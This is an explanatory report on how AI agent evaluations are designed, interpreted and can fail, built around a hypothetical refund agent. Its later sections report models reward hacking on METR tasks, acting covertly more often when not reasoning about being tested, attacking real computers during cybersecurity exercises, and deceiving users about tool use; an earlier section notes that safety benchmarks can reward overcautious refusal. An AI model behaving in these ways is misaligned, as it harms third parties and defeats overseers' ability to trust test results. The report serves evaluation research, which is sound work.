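The retailer's contract could let it cancel if the agent pays more than two of 200 fraudsters in a test, but chance affects the result. An agent with a true payout rate of 1 per cent would fail about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 3 per cent would pass about 6 per cent of the time.

Suppose the maker improves the agent, and a new test of 300 fraudulent requests produces no payouts. If the true payout rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be

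0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If an agent refuses all 300 fraudulent requests in a test, statisticians would put the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 per cent. An agent with that failure rate would pass all 300 trials only about 5 per cent of the time, and one with a higher rate would do so even less often. A common shortcut for estimating the bound, the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of trials. The result is encouraging, but it still allows for about 10,000 payouts in a million fraudulent requests. An agent that paid one fraudster in 1,000 would pass all 300 trials about 74 per cent of the time.

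This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the evaluator wrote 30 scenarios, such as a claim that a parcel never arrived, and worded each one in ten ways. An agent that refuses one version will probably refuse the others too, so the evaluator learns less from these 300 trials than it would from 300 separate scenarios.

Survey statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-class correlation, written *ρ*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. With *n* trials in groups of *m*, the effective number of independent trials is roughly

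*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55, independent trials. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 5.5 per cent, more than five times the earlier bound.

Kaur warns that this adjustment is only a rough guide, because it is designed to correct the uncertainty in an average, and the chance of seeing no failures can behave differently. A beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own payout rate, puts the bound at about 3.4 per cent for the same correlation. If all ten versions of a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 30 trials and the bound would be 9.5 per cent. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because all the results are the same, so it has to use earlier tests or state an assumption.

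Real tests can have strong correlations of this kind. METR times human experts on software tasks and, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has AI agents attempt each task six times. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, six runs of a task gave about as much information as 1.4 independent runs. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

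To claim that its agent paid no more than one fraudster in a million, the maker would need about three million independent trials without a payout, which would cost £300,000 at 10p a trial. With ten versions of each scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the rough adjustment raises the number to more than 16 million. If there were a single payout during the test, the maker would need about 4.7 million independent trials instead of three million.

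Ordinary software can sometimes reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a claim of one failure in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion clean runs. It also considers proving that a program cannot fail on most inputs and testing only the rest. Suppose the retailer's payment system rejects any refund without a courier's scan of the returned parcel, and this makes fraud impossible in 99.9 per cent of attempts. The agent could then pay up to one in 1,000 of the remaining attempts and still meet the one-in-a-million target. About 3,000 clean trials of those remaining attempts would support the claim, provided the payment system worked as intended.

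For an attack with several steps, what a test can establish depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. An evaluator tests an AI agent ten times on each step, and it fails every time. The evaluator wants to claim, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task in real use. According to the paper, the results support this claim for at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if it keeps its progress.

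The same distinction applies when a fraudster gets past the refund agent's identity check but is refused a refund. If he can ask again without repeating the check, a clean test record justifies much less confidence. The calculation also assumes that no step is easier in real use than in the test, which the test cannot establish.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A refund agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score on a fraud test that included only fraudsters. The retailer wants an agent that can tell fraudsters from honest customers, so this test has poor construct validity, meaning it doesn't adequately measure the property it is said to measure. More trials of the same test would not fix this, so the evaluator would have to add honest customers, including some with unusual but genuine complaints.

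In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer that published only the results for harmful requests could present an overcautious model as a safe one.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers design such tests. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks found in the proceedings of leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example, since people disagree about what counts as harm.

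Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12 per cent took all their questions from datasets that were easy to obtain. Questions chosen for convenience can leave out the hard cases. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

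Desai and colleagues looked for such evidence in the scores. If two benchmarks measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order. But benchmarks that supposedly measured the same safety property often ranked models very differently. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with each other, even when they covered different subjects.

One widely used bias test, BBQ, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. When models were ranked by BBQ accuracy, the order was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

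Disagreement between two benchmarks does not prove that either is bad, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Bias in hiring and bias in medical advice may be different problems, and a model could have one without the other. The retailer could avoid some of this difficulty by asking about something narrower than "safety", such as how often the agent refunds a parcel that the customer never returned.

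### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance or worst failure. When an evaluator fails to get a model to do something, the model may be unable to do it, or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. A test result gives a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better harness or a larger budget might reveal more. A model might also hold back if it recognises that it is being tested.

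OpenAI describes an AISI test on a cyber range in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the test did not establish an upper limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a similar pattern from its work with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget increased the success rate by about the same amount. AISI suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could change a judgement about whether the model was dangerous.

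The harness affects whether a model can use the extra budget. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long task may push its early work out of reach. AISI used "compaction", which summarizes the important parts of earlier work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 also did better on long hacking tasks with compaction. An evaluator that leaves it out could mistake a weakness in the evaluator's own software for a weakness in the model.

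AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit. At that price, a 5 per cent success rate works out at $200 per success, which a criminal might pay to break into a company. Irregular divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes and calls the result the cost per success. This figure is often more useful than the success rate, because an attacker who rarely succeeds can afford to keep trying when attempts are cheap.

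A very large budget can mislead in the other direction. Few people would spend £10,000 of computing time to steal a £50 refund, so a successful attack at that price would exaggerate the retailer's risk. OpenAI advises evaluators to match the budget to the attacker. A foreign intelligence service attacking a bank would justify a much larger budget.

It is unclear how far AISI's findings apply outside cybersecurity. AISI says METR's results suggest that larger token budgets may not keep helping with all software tasks. Evaluators also cannot always remove the token limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without one, success rates in AISI's tests would be too high to estimate reliably how difficult a task the models could handle. AISI would then need harder tasks as well as a larger budget.

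### Cheating and faulty scoring

A test can also overstate what a model can do. A grader who reads only the refund agent's messages might record a payout when the agent writes "your refund is on its way", even if the payment system rejected the refund. The payment log would show what happened. Many tasks have no such record, so evaluators have to decide what counts as success.

METR's tests show how much can depend on that decision. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. Software and staff look for runs in which a model may have cheated, and several people check those runs.

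METR's first results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the tasks. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting those successes. A reader who saw only the first figure would have thought GPT-5.4 could handle tasks about twice as long as the later estimate implied.

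GPT-5.6 Sol caused more trouble. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In its evaluation of the model, METR (2026) reported three estimates that depended on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
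| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

There is no clearly right way to score a run in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure could understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

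The tasks may also contain mistakes. When METR (2026) updated its test in January, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. A model can fail a flawed task because an important file is missing, or pass because the answer is in a folder it can open.

Using a language model as the grader saves time but adds another source of error. Having it grade the same answer repeatedly helps less than one might expect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports one set of tests in which ten ratings of the same item provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the grader tended to repeat its mistakes. An evaluator would learn more by having people check a sample of the grades.

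### What published reports leave out

Readers can look for these problems only if the report contains enough detail. Reed and colleagues compared the sections on chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for what such reports should contain. The reports accompanied three leading models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

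For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one of the three reports met the criterion fully or partly. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question from a test or full details of how the developer had tried to draw out the model's abilities. None specified what results would have shown its conclusions to be wrong. A developer that does not specify this in advance can explain away almost any score.

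Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no scores for human experts, while the other two companies gave expert scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results looked like modest improvements on earlier Gemini models, but when Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

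McCaslin helped create STREAM, so the comparison is partly an argument for using it. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and companies may have improved their reporting since. But most of the details missing from one company's report appeared in another's, which shows that better reporting was feasible.

Kaur found similar gaps in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models. Only one result included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no document gave the information needed to account for related trials. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, recorded problems with four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the total could be anywhere from four to 20. Users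 would want to know the rate of harmful responses, since responses are what they receive.

### What a good report must state

OpenAI and the creators of STREAM recommend many of the same disclosures. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and asks them to run at least one version of a test through its own Codex tool. This makes sense when customers use Codex, but a report should say if the developer influenced the choice of harness. Drawing on these recommendations and Kaur's, a good report on the refund agent would state:

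- the claim, and what result would have counted against it, both decided before the test
- the exact version of the agent and its underlying model, with the tools, refund limit and safeguards that were active
- how the evaluator chose the tasks, how many separate scenarios there were, and at least one example
- the harness, the number of attempts, and the tokens, time and money allowed, including whether results were still changing at the limit
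- the scoring rule, who or what applied it, and how the evaluator handled cheating, refusals and faulty tasks
- the number of failures and trials, with a confidence bound that allows for related trials
- a useful comparison, such as how often the retailer's own staff pay the same fraudsters
- the dates of the test

Some of these details could help a fraudster, or let the maker train its agent on the test. The evaluator can keep most of the messages private and publish one redacted example. Reed and colleagues also accepted a third party's confirmation when a developer withheld details for security reasons.

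With this information, the evaluator could expand "six of 200" to say that version 4.2 of the agent, with a £100 refund limit, paid six of 200 fraudulent requests between 2 and 6 March. Each request came from a separate scenario, and the evaluator tried it once, so the agent's true payout rate for single attempts of this kind is probably between 1 and 6 per cent.

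## Why a test result may not hold in a later setting

In March, version 4.2 of the agent paid six of 200 fraudsters. The retailer wants to know how many it will pay in November, when the Christmas shoppers arrive. To get from one to the other, it has to reason roughly like this:

1. The agent paid few fraudsters in the test.
2. The retailer's shop will resemble the test in every way that affects how often the agent pays.
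3. So the agent will pay few fraudsters in the retailer's shop.

A good test report supports the first statement, but the second needs separate evidence because the evaluator may know nothing about the retailer's customers or order system. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other users, settings, versions and times. A bigger test doesn't improve it. Sending 2,000 messages instead of 200 would give a more precise figure for March, but the messages would be no more like the ones the retailer will get.

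The retailer can correct for some differences. Say the agent pays 1 per cent of fraudsters who claim that a parcel never arrived and 8 per cent of those who claim to have received the wrong item. If nine in ten test messages were about missing parcels, the overall rate in the test would be

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%.

A retailer whose fraudsters use the two stories equally often should expect 4.5 per cent. It can work this out if the report gives a result for each type of fraud, but not for a type that the evaluator never tried.

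| What changes after the test | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Users | Real customers forget to give an order number |
| Tasks and data | The test was about clothes, but the retailer sells phones |
| The system | The maker updates the language model or adds a tool |
| Attackers | Fraudsters share a message that worked |
| Other AI systems | Customers send their own AI agents to ask for refunds |

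### Medical advice with and without people

An AI system can do well when tested alone but badly when used by the people it is meant to help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having certain symptoms at home. Each participant chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that informed the choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

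The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a health website. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
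|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and they were better at naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because people left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people failed to pick out the correct ones. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

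Cheaper tests, such as medical exam questions or simulated patients, would not have revealed the problem. The models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20 per cent. Simulated patients were little better as a guide to how real people would do, because they named the right conditions in different scenarios.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also weren't ill, so they had less reason to take care. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well patients would do with a current model. But Bean and colleagues note that better exam results might only widen the gap between a model's medical knowledge and what its users get out of it. They want developers to test medical systems with real users before releasing them. *Reality Check* (Schwartz,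 Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the wider case for field tests of AI, but it is a position paper and reports no new measurements.

Makers of refund agents can easily test them on complaints that are clearer than the ones customers actually write. An evaluator who writes 200 clear, complete complaints will learn little about how the agent handles a customer who types "wheres my stuff" and then gets annoyed. Testing with a few dozen people who have real grievances might be more informative than testing with thousands of simulated customers.

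### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Tasks and data can change even if the users have the same job. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. This chance is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital and got 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

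The Michigan team studied different patients from Epic and also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. The team considered those codes too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Some of the fall from Epic's figures may therefore come from the team's stricter definition. The original model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, so it could flag patients whom doctors were already treating.

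Later studies supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside studies of several Epic models.

| What the model predicts | Epic's own figure | Outside studies combined |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's condition getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
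| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| A missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure was almost exactly right for one model and far too high for others, and a hospital that saw only Epic's figures could not have known which were accurate. Averages also hide large differences between hospitals. In one study of nine sites, the sepsis model's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

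Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it with their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. This time the outside results (0.82 to 0.92) were similar to or better than Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86).

However, the alert threshold did not carry over from one hospital to another. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. Even with a threshold chosen for each site, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

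A refund agent that passes suspicious requests to staff could have the same problem. It might correctly rank requests from least to most suspicious at every shop, but a cut-off that suits a clothes shop could send half of a phone shop's honest customers to a long queue.

### Updates, determined fraudsters and other AI agents

The system itself may change soon after testing. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI had changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, and users' requests may have changed too, so the study cannot show which mattered more. Either way, a rate measured in a model's first week could be wrong a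 few months later, even under the same model name.

New tools can matter more than new wording. If the maker lets the agent issue gift cards, which nobody tested in March, the £100 limit on refunds may not apply to them.

Honest customers seldom change their behaviour because of how the agent treats other people, but fraudsters do. Imagine that they discover a story that works 60 per cent of the time and pass it around. Once half of all fraudulent messages use that story, and the rest still succeed 3 per cent of the time, the payout rate becomes

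0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 3% = 31.5%.

The agent is as good as it was in March, but the fraudsters no longer send the mix of messages used in the test. Developers adapt too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes how misuse had changed since its 2025 reports. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A year-old test could therefore overstate or understate how well those safeguards work now.

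Two AI agents that each passed their own tests can still fail when they work together. A retailer's agent might pay a refund whenever a courier's agent confirms a return, and the courier's agent might confirm a return whenever the customer enters a tracking number. Each rule could look reasonable to an evaluator who saw only one of the agents, but together they could let a fraudster get a refund with an old tracking number.

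There is much less evidence about settings with several agents than about the other changes. Anthropic is still adapting its alignment audits to include them. It has run one simulation in which a model could find notes from other agents on how to carry out a cyberattack. None of the eight production models it tested attacked, but an experimental model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. The other agents were present only through their notes, so the simulation provides little evidence about how models behave with agents that can reply.

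### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A small test will probably miss a rare failure, which can then appear in use even if nothing has changed since the test. If a retailer's agent reveals another customer's address in one conversation in 10,000 and handles a million conversations a year, the retailer should expect about 100 leaks a year.

Evaluators can seldom test a million conversations in advance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead run a smaller test and extrapolate from the messages that came closest to causing a failure. Because a language model's answers vary, a message it handled well once may still have, say, a one in 1,000 chance of causing a failure. The researchers call this chance the message's elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate it by sending the message many times, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities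 the model gives to each possible next word.

The forecast uses only the ten test messages with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one message in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, when *n* is large,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where the evaluator finds *C* and *k* by fitting a line to those ten messages. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set.

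For example, an evaluator might test 1,000 messages and find that one in 100 has at least a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a leak, while one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1 per cent chance. Between those two points, −ln *Q* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The method assumes that it will fall by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of messages.

| Number of messages | Chance of a leak from the worst message expected | Source |
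|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Small risks also add up. If 10,000 customers each send a message with a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. But without the method, a test in which every request failed would have given them no figure at all. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with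 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

The method assumes that later messages come from the same mixture as the test messages, that attackers do not change their approach when they fail, and that the test is large enough to include some of the truly unusual messages. If one type of message is far more dangerous than anything in the test, the curve will not show it. The curve also depends on only ten messages, so chance in choosing the test messages can change the forecast. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer.

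A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were reliable. The set consisted of 309 requests, each in 25 wordings, and the researchers split it at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts. This makes the later messages more like the test messages than a retailer could count on. Both studies are good evidence that evaluators can forecast the effect of more messages, but neither shows that they can forecast the effect of a different group of users.

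### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike an ordinary product, might behave better because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, a test. If the model then acts differently, the result may not hold in the shop, however carefully the evaluator copied the retailer's products and customers.

A hypothetical agent breaks a rule 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 99 per cent of test conversations and 5 per cent of real ones, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 1 per cent, but the rate in the retailer's real conversations will be 4.8 per cent. More testing of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in the 1 per cent figure, even though it is wrong for the retailer.

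Researchers can check for evaluation awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test, searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or looking for signs of awareness in its internal activity. None of these methods proves that awareness changed the model's behaviour. To find that out, researchers have to alter the model's apparent belief about whether it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

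Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of tests and real conversations. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the runs from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. The format often revealed that a run was a test, for instance because the question looked like an exam.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In 26.8 per cent of runs in tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. It did so in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and never in tests of coding and mathematics, although it could identify nearly all of those as tests when asked.

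A model's written reasoning may also be incomplete. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in 0.8 per cent of cases, while its internal activity showed signs of unstated awareness of testing in 6.5 per cent. Such signs are harder to interpret than a written statement, but they suggest that an evaluator who reads only the model's reasoning will miss some cases.

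The most direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers measured how often o3 acted covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed its remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks. So o3 behaved better when it thought about being tested, but it misbehaved fairly often either way, and the tests still detected it. Apollo Research uses these findings to argue that outside evaluators need access to models' reasoning and internal activity. Such access would also help Apollo's own work.

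A later test of GPT-5.5 had a more reassuring result. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model could have tried to avoid this by giving wrong answers on purpose, but it scored 100 per cent on two sets of questions and 99.6 per cent on a third. However, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of the samples, compared with 0 per cent of comparison samples.

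GPT-5.5's suspicion that its honesty was being tested doesn't seem to explain its honest answers, unless it often recognised the test without writing that down. Its scores imply that it also answered almost every question correctly in the 48 per cent of samples that showed weak signs of suspicion or none.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real computers

In 2026 Anthropic found models that appeared to mistake a real setting for a test. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the models were attacking real computers.

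On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents that occurred during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. An Anthropic partner had built the exercises, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed.

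| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | Decided that the internet was a copy, then stopped when it realised otherwise |
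| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's system after trying to abandon an impossible task | Treated the system as part of the exercise |

Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had gone back to points in the transcripts, changed the evidence about whether the surroundings were real, and let the models continue. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence that they were real was stronger, and stopped only when it was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

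Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence about whether it had permission. In the unaltered transcript, it went on to interact with the real company's systems in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23 per cent, and a firmer message from the operator reduced it to zero. An evaluator who changed only how real the target looked would have missed the effect of permission.

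Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It also made a late change to Mythos 5's training. It had made one version with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it, and now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

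Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise and run it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. The situation was in fact fake, so the new test has the same weakness as the old ones. On the real internet, the newer models may be safer than these figures suggest, or they may wrongly conclude that the situation is fake there too. The test software was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not predict how often these models would cause harm in ordinary use.

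Customers would not normally meet these conditions. The models had been told to attack something and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate independently. But a configuration mistake cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

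### Checking predictions after release

Tests can still be useful. Epic's own figures were close to the truth for two of the five models that Patel and colleagues compared, and evaluators can forecast some rare failures to within a factor of ten. A better way to judge a test is to record its prediction before the model is released and compare it with the outcomes counted afterward.

OpenAI has used real conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release. The company announced the method on 16 June in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams and colleagues, who work there, describe how it works. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off just after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. After the release, they apply the same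 check to real traffic.

The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving a user about a tool. The team fixed its predictions before looking at the real results, though it had updated the method after the model came out. The team also applied the method to earlier releases and compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before.

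The real rate of banned content changed by at least half between one model and the next in 13 cases. The simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven, about as often as chance. Prompts that evaluators choose because they cause failures may help find weaknesses, but they were a poor guide to whether users would see more failures or fewer.

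The new simulation method was less impressive when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. The simple assumption was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed. Of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in eight. A buyer could reasonably start from the previous model's rate and use tests mainly to look for large changes.

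The worst prediction was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulation software and the software that runs ChatGPT. When the researchers removed errors of that kind from their calculations, the largest remaining error was about 2.5-fold. In this study, an inaccurate copy of the system caused larger prediction errors than a change in what users asked.

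These results come from ordinary chat. The team left out business customers, conversations with attached files and other products, and it simulated only one reply at a time. A model graded both the predictions and the real traffic, so any misbehaviour it could not recognise would be missing from both. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

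Evaluators outside the company have a harder task because, according to OpenAI, they generally can't get access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. With the public data, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64 per cent of comparisons, slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

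The retailer is in a better position than those evaluators because it has its own customers' messages. Before signing the contract, it could remove personal details from last November's refund requests and give them to the new agent with payments switched off. It already knows which of those customers it caught committing fraud. The test would show how the agent handles the shop's products and its customers' spelling, but not how fraudsters respond when the agent refuses a refund, because last November's fraudsters were not responding to this agent.

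## Keeping assurance valid after the test

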